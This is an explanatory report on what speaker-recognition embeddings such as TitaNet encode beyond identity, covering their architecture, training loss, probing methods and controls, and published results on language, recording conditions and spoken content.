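# What speaker-recognition embeddings such as TitaNet encode besides the speaker's identity

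## What is a speaker embedding, and why would it hold more than the speaker?

A speaker embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, computed from a recording by a neural network or a statistical model, that is meant to represent who is speaking. Recordings of the same person should produce embeddings that are close together, and recordings of different people should produce embeddings that are far apart. Speaker recognition software uses embeddings for identification (picking a voice out of a known set), verification (deciding whether two recordings come from the same person) and diarization (working out who spoke when in a conversation). Speech synthesisers also use them to specify the voice to imitate.

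TitaNet, which NVIDIA researchers published in 2021, is a network of this kind. They trained it only to tell speakers apart, but its embeddings also carry other information. Stan (2023), in *Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures*, tested six such networks, including TitaNet, and could recover recording conditions and some information about the words from all six. Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings*, found a feature for Spanish and another for hold music in a TitaNet tuned for telephone audio. Anything an embedding reveals other than the speaker's identity is called residual information. It comes mostly from how engineers build and train these networks.

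### How verification works

Suppose a bank wants to recognise a customer by voice. The customer first speaks for a few seconds, and the system computes an embedding and stores it. This is enrolment. When somebody later calls and claims to be that customer, the system computes a second embedding from the call, the test recording, and compares the two. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the embeddings:

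$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_1,\mathbf{e}_2)=\frac{\mathbf{e}_1\cdot\mathbf{e}_2}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_1\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_2\rVert}$$

The score depends only on the directions of the two embeddings, not their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the score passes a threshold, the system accepts the caller.

In practice, even two recordings of the same person reading in the same language usually have embeddings that point in noticeably different directions. Stan used recordings of 46 Romanian speakers reading the same prompts. The average cosine similarity between TitaNet embeddings was 0.702 for two recordings of one person and 0.132 for recordings of two different people, which correspond to angles of about 45 and 82 degrees.

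Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The system can accept an impostor (a false acceptance) or reject the real customer (a false rejection), and a stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where both errors occur at the same rate. It is the field's standard measure, although a bank more concerned about false acceptances would choose a stricter threshold. The right threshold also depends on the audio. *Benchmarking Speaker Embedders in the Sub-Second Regime for Real-Time Voice AI Agents* (Gautam, 2026) found that the equal-error threshold of the large TitaNet was 0.30 on live phone traffic and 0.27 when the same audio was cut to 700 milliseconds.

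### TitaNet step by step

Before neural networks became standard, the usual embedding was the i-vector, a short vector from a statistical model that summarises how the sounds of a recording differ from those of speech in general. The x-vector, introduced in 2018, comes from a neural network that analyses short stretches of sound and pools the results over the whole recording. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) refined the x-vector design with a network that can give more weight to different moments of the recording for different aspects of the voice. *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors* (Raj, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) found that the older x-vectors, too, contain information besides the speaker's identity, such as spoken content and channel information.

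*TitaNet* (Koluguri, Park and Ginsburg, 2021) takes its encoder, the larger part of the network, from ContextNet, a network for transcribing speech. Its input is a mel spectrogram, which records the sound's energy over time in 80 frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch. The energy is measured in overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds. Three seconds of audio become a grid of about 300 by 80, or 24,000 numbers, which the network reduces to 192. No step removes silence, noise or music beforehand. Koluguri and colleagues left out a speech detector to avoid depending on a second model.

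The encoder then slides short filters along the time axis. Inside the network, the data runs in parallel streams of numbers called channels, and in an ordinary convolution every filter covers all channels at once. TitaNet uses depth-wise separable convolutions, which first run one filter per channel over 3, 7, 11 or 15 frames and then mix the channels at each frame. With 1,024 channels and filters 11 frames wide, an ordinary layer has about 11.5 million weights and a separable one about 1.06 million.

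Filters this short cover only a fraction of a second. Squeeze-and-excitation blocks supply the wider context. In the notation of Desplanques and colleagues, whose network has the same device, let $\mathbf{h}_t$ be the channel values at frame $t$ of $T$:

$$\mathbf{z}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbf{h}_t,\qquad \mathbf{s}=\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_2 f(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_1)+\mathbf{b}_2\big)$$

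The "squeeze" averages each channel over the whole recording. The "excitation" turns those averages into one weight per channel, which the function $\sigma$ keeps between 0 and 1, and the block multiplies the channel by that weight in every frame. A steady hum or a bar of music therefore affects how the network processes every frame, including those where only the voice is audible. Using the whole recording this way improves accuracy. When Desplanques and colleagues removed the blocks from ECAPA-TDNN, its EER rose from 1.01% to 1.27%.

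After the encoder there is still one set of channel values per frame, and recordings differ in length. Attentive statistics pooling, which Okabe, Koshinaka and Shinoda (2018), in *Attentive Statistics Pooling for Deep Speaker Embedding*, proposed, solves this with a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation over time. In the later version of Desplanques and colleagues each channel $c$ has its own weights $\alpha_{t,c}$, which sum to 1 over the frames:

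$$\tilde\mu_c=\sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c},\qquad \tilde\sigma_c=\sqrt{\sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\,h_{t,c}^2-\tilde\mu_c^2}$$

In TitaNet, the pooled result has 3,072 numbers, whatever the length of the recording. A linear layer reduces these to the 192 numbers that make up the embedding. During training, the embedding feeds into one more layer, which has one output for each training speaker and isn't used for verification.

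### What the training rewards

Training is a naming game. The network receives a clip, and the final layer assigns a probability to each speaker in the training set. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the additive angular margin loss, which Deng and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, devised for face recognition. It averages the negative logarithm of the true speaker's probability over the clips, which works out as:

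$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq y_i}\exp\big(s\,[\cos\theta_j-\cos(\theta_{y_i}+m)]\big)\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of clips in a batch and $y_i$ is the true speaker of clip $i$. The final layer holds one direction for each training speaker, and $\theta_j$ is the angle between the clip's embedding and the direction of speaker $j$. The scale $s$ sharpens the probabilities. The margin $m$ is added only to the true speaker's angle, which makes that speaker harder to identify during training. Koluguri and colleagues report a margin of 30 and a scale of 0.2, but these values are almost certainly swapped, since Desplanques and colleagues give a margin of 0.2 and a scale of 30 for the same loss.

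Suppose the network is choosing between two speakers, and an embedding lies 40 degrees from the right speaker's direction and 60 degrees from the other's. Without a margin, the network would assign the right speaker a probability of 99.97%, leaving training almost nothing to correct. With a margin of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, the loss is computed as if the 40 degrees were 51. The probability drops to 97.6% and the loss is some 70 times larger, so training keeps moving the embedding towards the right speaker's direction. This produces tight clusters with wide gaps between them, which suits a system that later compares embeddings by angle.

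Speaker labels are the only labels in this formula. It has no term for language, noise, music or words.

Koluguri and colleagues assembled the training clips from six collections:

| Collection | Kind of speech | Speakers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1 | celebrities on YouTube | 1,211 | 227 |
| VoxCeleb2 | celebrities on YouTube | 5,994 | 1,895 |
| SRE 2004–2008 | mostly telephone calls | 3,787 | 503 |
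| Fisher | telephone calls | 951 | 162 |
| Switchboard (cellular) | mobile telephone calls | 2,400 | 247 |
| LibriSpeech | audiobooks | 2,338 | 336 |
| Total | | 16,681 | 3,373 |

They also altered clips during training, a practice known as augmentation. They added simulated room echo, sped the audio up or slowed it down by 5%, and blanked out patches of the spectrogram. The paper does not name MUSAN, a collection of music, speech and noise, but NVIDIA's documentation, *NeMo Speaker Recognition Configuration Files*, mentions mixing clips from it into the training audio.

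The network comes in three sizes, with 6.4, 13.4 and 25.3 million parameters. On VoxCeleb1's cleaned test list, the largest reached an EER of 0.68%, which NVIDIA's *TitaNet-L* model card also reports, and the smallest reached 1.15%. Koluguri and colleagues reported 2.97% for the x-vector on the same test. *Disentangled Representation Learning for Multilingual Speaker Recognition* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the list has 18,802 same-speaker and 18,809 different-speaker comparisons, so at 0.68% the largest network wrongly rejects about 128 same-speaker pairs and wrongly accepts about 128 different-speaker pairs.

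These results date from 2021 and come from an easy test. Gautam measured an EER of 29.62% for the same large model on snippets of telephone speech shorter than a second, but warns against comparing that with the VoxCeleb figure because the task is much harder. More importantly for this report, Nam and colleagues expect the VoxCeleb test to contain very few pairs in which one person speaks two languages, so a network could mix language into identity and still score very well.

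### Why residual information survives

The first reason is the training set. Any property that stays constant for each training speaker and differs between speakers helps to identify them, whether or not it has anything to do with the voice. The sound of a telephone line is one example. Roughly 7,100 of the 16,681 training speakers come from the three telephone collections, if all of the SRE material counts as telephone speech, and each collection has its own speakers. Recognising the sound of a telephone line therefore rules out more than half of the candidates. Picking one speaker out of 16,681, all equally likely, takes about 14 bits of information, and the telephone sound provides about 1.2 of them. Recognising that sound is surely easier than telling two similar voices apart.

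Language fits that description well. Nam and colleagues report that annotators found 15 languages in VoxCeleb1, so NVIDIA's model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, can only be approximately right in describing the training data as English speech. *VoxSRC 2021* (2022), by the organisers of a yearly speaker recognition contest, notes that English is the most common training language and that samples of one person in two languages are rare. A clip in Korean therefore shrinks the list of candidates from thousands to a handful, and this clue is almost always reliable because hardly anyone in the data switches languages.

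Microphones and rooms are a weaker case, since most VoxCeleb speakers appear in several videos. Chung, Huh and Mun (2019), in *Delving into VoxCeleb*, point out that each speaker still appears in a finite number of environments, which allows a network to memorise the surroundings along with the voice. They tested this on 9,486 pairs of clips, where both clips in a pair came from the same speaker and, in half of the pairs, also from the same video. After ordinary speaker training, a network could separate the same-video pairs from the others with an EER of about 20%, where guessing would give 50%. The network was not TitaNet and was trained only on VoxCeleb1, but the argument about the data also applies to TitaNet.

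However, an embedding can keep clues that do not help identify the speaker, as long as they do not interfere with identification. The loss rises only when an embedding moves away from its own speaker's direction or towards another speaker's. Suppose a speaker appears in one video with background music and in another without. Both clips have the same target, so training pushes the network to ignore the music. But this push weakens once the correct speaker scores well above the others, and any remaining trace of music barely raises the loss if it does not resemble another speaker.

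A simple model shows how much room this leaves for other information. In it, each embedding is the sum of an identity part, which is the same in all of a person's recordings, and a remainder, which is orthogonal to the identity part and unrelated from one recording to the next. If the remainder accounts for a share $r$ of the squared length, the cosine between two recordings of that person is $1-r$. Stan's average of 0.702 would put $r$ at about 0.3. Real embeddings will not divide this cleanly, and part of the remainder must be the normal variation of a human voice from one sentence to the next. Still, a network can separate speakers very well with a good deal of its embedding left for other information.

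Augmentation works against this by presenting the same voice with and without added echo or music. A direction that follows the echo or music then makes the voice harder to match across clips, so training should shrink it. How much it shrinks has to be measured, and Pluth and colleagues still found their hold-music feature, whatever augmentation the original model had received. Augmentation also affects only properties that engineers can vary by processing the audio. They can add a room's echo to a clip with a few lines of code, but none of the alterations in TitaNet's training turns a clip of someone speaking English into the same person speaking Spanish, so the link between speaker and language is unchanged.

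Pooling also averages over whatever the recording contains. If music fills a third of the frames and the weights are equal, a third of the mean comes from music. The attention weights can reduce that share, and Desplanques and colleagues remark that one can regard them as a built-in detector of irrelevant, non-speech frames. But the weights are never exactly zero, and the training objective does not directly require the model to ignore music. Pooling also lets the spoken words affect the embedding. Over several minutes of talk, the vowels and consonants largely average out, but in a two-second clip the mean depends heavily on which ones occur. TitaNet's training used chunks of 1.5 to 3 seconds wherever a segment was longer than that.

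A network of this type can learn to recognize something as abstract as a language. *A Compact End-to-End Model with Local and Global Context* (2022) describes TitaNet-LID, a close relative of TitaNet that has the same kind of convolutions and squeeze-and-excitation blocks and is built to identify the spoken language. We can't tell from the architecture alone whether a TitaNet trained only on speaker labels also learns to distinguish languages.

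### Traits of the speaker and properties of the recording

A good speaker embedding should carry some information about sex and accent, because both help make a voice recognisable. In Stan's data, the average TitaNet score between different speakers was 0.132 overall, but 0.187 when both were women and 0.156 when both were men. The higher scores reflect the fact that people of the same sex sound more alike. Stan therefore counts the ability to predict sex from an embedding as a success and the ability to predict recording conditions as a failure.

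If the same person made another recording tomorrow, their sex and accent would stay the same, so these are traits of the speaker. The background noise, music, telephone line and words could all be different, so these are properties of the recording. The distinction matters for verification because a trait can only make two people look too similar, whereas a property of the recording can also make two recordings of one person look like different people. Some cases fall in between. Age changes slowly, mood can change within a call, and a microphone looks like a trait if someone always calls from the same phone.

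Language is the most awkward of these because it is constant for some speakers and varies for others. For a person who speaks only one language, it behaves like an accent. But Nam and colleagues cite estimates that 60 to 75 percent of the world's population speak at least two, and these people can use one language at enrolment and another at test. Nam and colleagues also cite the observation that people sound different in a foreign language than in their mother tongue. A network trained on data in which hardly anyone switches languages has little chance to learn that one person's language can vary, and verification errors do rise when bilingual speakers change language between the two recordings.

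## How can one test what an embedding contains?

The 192 numbers of a TitaNet embedding have no labels, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the speaker was talking Spanish. The standard test is probing: train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the recording from the embedding alone. To find out whether embeddings reveal the language, a researcher would:

1. Freeze the speaker network, so that the experiment cannot add information to it.
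2. Compute an embedding for each of, say, 2,000 recordings.
3. Label each recording as Spanish or English.
4. Train the probe on some of the embeddings and their labels.
5. Run the probe on the remaining embeddings and compare its accuracy with chance, which is 50% if the two languages are equally common.

The simplest common probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the embedding $\mathbf{e}$ by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability:

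$$p(\text{Spanish}\mid\mathbf{e})=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}+b),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Training chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a Spanish recording and 0 for an English one. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. For TitaNet this probe has 193 adjustable numbers. It ignores everything about an embedding except how far it lies along the direction $\mathbf{w}$.

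### Linear and nonlinear probes

Logistic regression is a linear probe, so it succeeds only if a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers is enough to predict the property. If it fails, the embedding may still encode the property in another form. Suppose two numbers in the embedding are each +1 or −1, and the speaker is speaking Spanish exactly when the two signs match. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates Spanish from other languages, but a probe with a hidden layer can learn the rule easily.

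A nonlinear probe finds more than a linear one, but its success is harder to interpret. In *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) used a probe with a hidden layer of 500 units. For a 192-number embedding and a two-way question, such a probe would have about 97,000 adjustable numbers. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that a weak probe may miss information encoded in a complex form, while a powerful one may learn part of the task itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that an expressive enough probe recovers any property that can be computed from its input.

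It is sensible to run both linear and nonlinear probes, and their results often agree. Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, probed general-purpose speech networks for traits such as sex, age and dialect and found no significant gain from adding a hidden layer to the probe. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) argues that age needs a nonlinear probe, but one of its two examples of such a probe, ridge regression, is linear.

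### The controls

The most important control for a speaker embedding is to test the probe on speakers who are not in its training data. Suppose 100 people each speak one language, and recordings of all 100 appear in both the training and the test data. The probe can then label the Spanish recordings correctly by learning which people speak Spanish, without learning anything about the language itself. Herron and colleagues found that their linear probes did far better on the training speakers than on new ones, because the probes had learned to map particular people to groups.

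In a space of 192 dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to 193 points into any two groups, unless the points are specially aligned. Good speaker embeddings form one tight cluster per person, so each speaker acts much like a single point. If a researcher labelled each of 100 speakers by coin toss, a linear probe trained on those labels should therefore be able to predict them in new recordings of the same people. With 386 speakers, half of all possible coin-toss labellings would still be separable.

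Coin tosses of this kind are also a useful control. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in a language task a random label and trained a second probe to predict those labels. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. High accuracy on both tasks shows little about the real property. They reasoned that the representation can't contain random labels, so only the probe can learn them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this, because accuracy on the random task fell substantially when the representation came from a random model. The objection clearly holds for speaker embeddings, since a random label for each person is easy to learn exactly when the embedding identifies the person.

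A different check is to shuffle the labels recording by recording, which breaks every link between label and speaker. If accuracy on new recordings doesn't then fall to chance, the experiment has a leak.

Probes can also be run on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. Background noise raises the energy in many frames, and even random filters will pass some of that on to the embedding. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, made this comparison for an image network, using linear probes to predict where people and animals stood in drawn scenes. The probes explained 88% of the variation in position on the trained network and 66% on an untrained copy, once the researchers had tuned the penalty on the probes' weights. Plain acoustic features, such as the average energy in each of TitaNet's 80 frequency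 bands, make a similar baseline. If the embedding does no better than these baselines, the information is still in it and an eavesdropper could still use it, but the result is not evidence that training put it there.

Uneven classes can also make a probe's accuracy misleading. In Chiu and colleagues' data, collections of emotional speech make up 16% of the corpus, and all other recordings are labelled "neutral". If the collections' share of recordings is similar, a probe that always answers "neutral" is right at least 84% of the time. Their probe on ECAPA-TDNN embeddings scored 91.7% for emotion on the validation data and 88.5% on a test set of 200 recordings, where sampling error alone is about 4 points either way. These scores are much less impressive against a baseline of 84% than against the 12.5% that eight equally common emotions would give. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies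 for each class, corrects for this imbalance. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found that it differed from plain accuracy by up to 0.55 on one very uneven set of labels.

The emotional recordings also come from separate collections, so a probe could score well by recognising the studio. Neither testing on new speakers nor shuffling the labels will expose this confounding. The problem also occurs outside speech research. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes that supposedly detect whether a language model is taking a test, and concluded that they had learned to recognise the layout of benchmark questions. Similarly, a probe for spoken language would be confounded if all the Spanish recordings came from call centres and all the English ones from YouTube. The remedy is to collect both languages from both sources or, better, from the same bilingual people.

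Negative results need controls as well. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) treats this as a question of statistical power, because a failed probe is informative only if that much data would have been enough to detect the property at a given strength.

### An early study of eight properties

Wang, Qian and Yu applied this method to speaker embeddings in *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025). They did the work in 2017, before TitaNet, but posted the paper only in December 2025. The paper compares the i-vector with two embeddings from neural networks. The d-vector averages the values that a network trained to identify speakers produces for each frame. The s-vector, or sequence vector, is the final state of an LSTM, a network that reads the frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones.

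The recordings came from RSR2015, a collection in which 300 people each read the same 30 sentences in nine sessions. The average recording lasts 3.2 seconds. Wang and colleagues built the embeddings with 97 of the speakers and ran the probes on 106 others. Most probes had one hidden layer.

| Property | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker (106) | 0.9% | i-vector best, s-vector worst |
| Sentence (30) | 3.3% | i-vector and s-vector near 100%, d-vector nearly 95% |
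| Words present (147 yes-or-no questions) | | s-vector best above 300 dimensions, d-vector fails |
| Order of two joined utterances | 50% | s-vector near 100%, i-vector poor, d-vector at chance |
| Length (4 bands) | 25% | i-vector and s-vector better than d-vector |
| Handset (6) | 16.7% | all three well above chance |
| Sex | about 50% | all three above 97% |
| Speaking rate (3) | 33.3% | i-vector 90%, d-vector 95%, s-vector 77% |

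The word-order result is the clearest, because simple arithmetic predicts it. The researchers joined two utterances, gave the probe the embeddings of both parts and of the whole, and asked which part came first. If the parts have $T_1$ and $T_2$ frames with averages $\mathbf{m}_1$ and $\mathbf{m}_2$, the average of the whole is

$$\frac{T_1\mathbf{m}_1+T_2\mathbf{m}_2}{T_1+T_2}$$

in either order. The d-vector is such an average, and the i-vector also comes from totals over frames, so neither can show which part came first. The LSTM reads in sequence and can. TitaNet's pooling also adds up over time, so by the same argument it should lose the order of long stretches of speech, although its filters let through the order of neighbouring sounds.

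The LSTM that produces the s-vector learned poorly from speaker labels alone, so Wang and colleagues also trained it to identify which of the 30 sentences was spoken. The i-vector had no such training, so its near-perfect score is better evidence than the s-vector's success that an embedding can pick up the words without being trained to. But telling 30 known sentences apart is much easier than transcribing speech, since each sentence has its own mixture of sounds.

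A probe could identify which of 30 sentences was spoken from the d-vector nearly 95% of the time, and knowing the sentence means knowing every word in it. Yet Wang and colleagues conclude from a separate word test that averaging removes most of the information about words. It is more likely that the word test was harder. It used logistic regression, while the sentence test used a probe with a hidden layer, and it counted an utterance as correct only if the probes got all its words right. If each probe is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, they get every word of an eight-word sentence right only 43% of the time.

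The paper has few controls by today's standards. It compares results with chance, but not with probes trained on random labels or with an untrained network, and it does not report whether the probes for handset or sex were tested on new speakers. The slow and fast speech came from stretching normal recordings, so the probe for speaking rate may have detected traces of the processing. Later studies of x-vectors and of Romanian recordings examined similar questions with newer embeddings.

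### Recoverable, simple, or used?

A good probe result supports only the claim that the information can be recovered from the embedding. Researchers often infer two stronger claims from it, which need separate tests.

| Claim | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| The information can be recovered | A probe of either kind that beats the controls on new speakers |
| It lies along a simple direction | A linear probe that still works when the conditions change, and a measure of how much of the embedding varies with the property |
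| The verification score depends on it | An experiment that changes or removes the property and measures the scores again |

A linear probe alone does not establish a simple direction, because a large enough collection of random features contains a weighted sum for almost anything. Kutluozen and colleagues showed this in a simulation with just two underlying quantities. Once an untrained network had about 100 outputs, a linear probe could read both quantities almost perfectly. They then turned the question round and predicted the features $\mathbf{e}$ from the quantities $\mathbf{z}$:

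$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert\mathbf{e}_i-\hat{\mathbf{e}}(\mathbf{z}_i)\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert\mathbf{e}_i-\bar{\mathbf{e}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{e}}(\mathbf{z})$ is the best linear prediction and $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$ is the average. The result is the share of the features' variation that a linear function of the quantities explains. It was about 0.2 in wide untrained networks and 0.99 in a network whose training penalised large weights, though a probe did equally well on both.

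They also trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on another. For the trained image network, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. The equivalent test for language would be to train a probe to detect Spanish in telephone calls and test it on YouTube clips. The probe should still work if the direction it found stands for Spanish, but it won't if that direction stands for Spanish over a particular telephone line.

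A probe can easily detect information that accounts for very little of the variation in an embedding. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) took a general speech network and trained it further to identify speakers. A probe could still recognise speech sounds in the network's top layers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variation there, while the speaker label explained nearly all of it. However, the recordings were audiobooks, so the speaker label also captures whatever stays the same across one reader's recordings, quite possibly including the microphone.

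Whether the score depends on the information is yet another matter. In a language model, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a layer can hold leftovers that later layers never use. Cosine similarity can't ignore a direction in that way, because it multiplies and adds along all of them. What matters is size. Scale two embeddings to length 1, pick a direction $\mathbf{u}$ that separates the languages, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be their positions along it. Then

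$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_1,\mathbf{e}_2)=a_1a_2+\mathbf{r}_1\cdot\mathbf{r}_2$$

where $\mathbf{r}_1$ and $\mathbf{r}_2$ are what remains of the embeddings. If Spanish recordings lie on average a distance $\delta$ to one side of a midpoint and English ones $\delta$ to the other, and the remainders don't vary with language, then switching language between two recordings of one person lowers the expected score by $2\delta^2$.

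With $\delta=0.1$, the drop is 0.02, tiny beside the gap of 0.57 that Stan measured between same-speaker and different-speaker scores. But if positions within each language are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, a probe would identify the language correctly 99.96% of the time. With $\delta=0.3$, the drop would be 0.18, nearly a third of the gap, but the probe's accuracy could hardly improve. Probe accuracy depends on how far apart the groups are relative to their spread, while the effect on the score depends on the distance itself. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a mismatch in three language models, where linear probes identified assigned personas much better than a method based on cosine similarity did.

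The direct test is to change the property and keep the speaker, for instance by comparing bilingual people's recordings within and across languages. Another is to delete the information and see whether recognition changes, but deleting it completely is difficult. When Jiang removed the direction that a probe had found in small sequence models, a new probe trained on what was left was as accurate as the first in every case tested. Removing one direction leaves any other copy of the property intact, so Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe beat chance, then compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing equally many random directions. In two pretrained models, the loss was 71% and 89% of the accuracy, against less than 3% for random directions.

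In *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation* (2020), Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues tried to remove the speaker's sex from x-vectors by rebuilding each embedding with a second network. The AUC of an existing sex classifier fell from 99% to 55%, where 50% is guessing, but the verification EER rose only from 1.72% to 2.36%. Rebuilding the embeddings without hiding anything raised the EER more, to 2.89%. Verification evidently doesn't need much of the information that classifier used, though the original scores may still have depended on it. Noé and colleagues concede that a new classifier trained on the altered embeddings might still detect the speaker's sex. Jiang recommends training such a classifier as a check.

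The study by Wang and colleagues provides more direct evidence about whether embeddings encode the words spoken, from an experiment without probes. They used the cosine similarity of i-vectors to check both who was speaking and whether the sentence was the right one. The EER was 0.35% when the right person read the wrong sentence and 1.13% when the wrong person read the right sentence. In these three-second clips, a change of sentence was therefore easier to detect from the score than a change of speaker. The researchers then built an embedding that combined the i-vector with an LSTM trained on sentence labels. Its best version cut the error for wrong sentences to 0.11% but raised the error for wrong speakers to 1.72%.

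## Can recording conditions, background music and words be read from the embedding?

Probes recover the microphone, the background sound and the sentence from x-vectors at rates far above chance. The evidence for TitaNet is more limited. It comes mainly from Stan's Romanian recordings, and the probe with the most striking score in that study may just have recognised the speakers.

Raj and colleagues used a method in 2019 that later studies have followed. They took 2,484 recordings from RedDots, a collection of short sentences read by 62 people, typically into a mobile phone. They made three copies of each recording, adding music to one, other people's speech (babble) to another and noise to the third, for a total of 9,936 clips including the originals. For every clip they computed x-vectors and i-vectors of 128 to 768 numbers. They trained probes with one hidden layer on a random 90% of the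 clips and tested them on the rest.

The random split is a weakness, though how much it matters depends on the property. All four versions of a recording contain the same voice reading the same sentence in the same session. The chance that a test clip's other three versions were all in the test set too is about one in a thousand, so almost every test clip had a near-copy in the training data.

### Session, microphone and room

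One of the probes predicted which session, or sitting, a clip came from, out of more than 800 (the paper gives 828 in one place and 848 in another). With the longer embeddings, it was right about 45% of the time for both x-vectors and i-vectors. Identifying the speaker and then picking one of that person's sessions at random would be right only 7.5% of the time (62 in 828), so the embeddings contain information beyond the speaker's identity.

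It is less clear what in the embedding identifies the session. The 2,484 recordings come from 828 sessions, an average of three per session. Each recording had four nearly identical versions, and because these could fall on both sides of the split, it was possible to find the session by recognising the recording itself. Keeping all four versions on the same side would have prevented this. Raj and colleagues report that most errors named another session of the same speaker, and that the confused sessions had similar acoustics and similar sentences, which suggests that the words helped.

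Stan tested whether a classifier could tell studio recordings from home recordings using embeddings from TitaNet and five other networks. Of the 46 speakers, 18 read in a professional studio and 28 read at home with semi-professional equipment because of the pandemic. Everyone read the same 712 sentences, which gave 32,752 recordings averaging just over four seconds. The classifier was a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual numbers in the embedding. On TitaNet embeddings it reached an F1 of 0.95. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect. Stan concludes that the acoustic artefacts of home recording influence the embeddings of all six networks.

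However, nobody recorded in both places, and Stan split the data at random by recording, so every speaker appears in both the training and the test set. A probe could therefore recognise the speaker and look up where that person had recorded. Suppose it identifies the speaker in a share $a$ of the recordings and otherwise picks somebody at random. The wrong person will still have recorded in the right kind of place with probability $(18/46)^2+(28/46)^2\approx 0.52$, so the expected score is

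$$a+(1-a)\times 0.52$$

Stan also trained a decision tree to identify the speaker, and on TitaNet it scored 0.90. The formula then gives 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.52 = 0.95, which is the score that Stan reports for the recording condition. The other networks come out much the same:

| Network | Speaker F1 | Condition score expected from speaker lookup | Condition F1 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyannote | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
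| SpeechBrain ECAPA-TDNN | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Clova AI | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| TitaNet | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| SpeakerNet | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| NVIDIA ECAPA-TDNN | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

This estimate is rough because it treats F1 as accuracy, but speaker lookup alone could explain the whole score for five networks and all but a hundredth of it for the sixth. The embeddings may well carry the recording conditions, but this test can't show it.

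The result for the signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how far the voice stands out above the background, has the same weakness. Stan trained LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict the ratio from TitaNet embeddings, and the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.747. But some homes are noisier than others, and studios are quieter than most homes, so knowing the speaker may help predict the ratio. A probe that only assigned each recording its speaker's average would reach a correlation equal to the square root of the share of variation that lies between speakers. If that share were 56%, the correlation would be about 0.75.

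Comparing recordings of one person gives better evidence. Most of Stan's speakers needed at least two sessions to record all the prompts, and the sessions differed in background noise, distance from the microphone, speaking rhythm and vocal effort. Stan plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, an algorithm that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. Within single speakers, the points often formed separate clusters that matched the sessions. This happened with all six networks, and more often for people who recorded at home. Recognising the speaker cannot explain clusters within one speaker's recordings. However, t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, and Stan matched clusters to sessions by eye. The clusters may also partly reflect rhythm and effort, which are properties of the voice rather than of the recording conditions.

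Stan's similarity scores are consistent with this. Two TitaNet embeddings of the same person had an average cosine similarity of 0.750 for studio speakers and 0.672 for home speakers, and TitaNet's EER was nearly five times as high for the home group. The three speakers with the worst error rates also had much poorer background conditions than the rest.

Another way round the speaker problem is to play the same speech into many microphones. Peri, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations*, used a collection called VOiCES, for which researchers played audiobook clips through a loudspeaker in real rooms. Microphones at fixed positions picked up the sound, while other loudspeakers played babble, television, music or nothing. Because several microphones heard the same clip, knowing the speaker or the sentence does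 not help a probe to name the microphone. The table gives the accuracy of probes on ordinary x-vectors, and on x-vectors from which a second network had tried to strip everything except identity:

| Property | Choices | x-vector | After stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 2 | 99.8% | 97.3% |
| Microphone | 20 | 91.0% | 57.4% |
| Background sound | 4 | 94.9% | 76.2% |
| Sentence (RedDots) | 10 | 98.0% | 80.3% |
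| Language (Mozilla recordings) | 4 | 97.2% | 95.3% |
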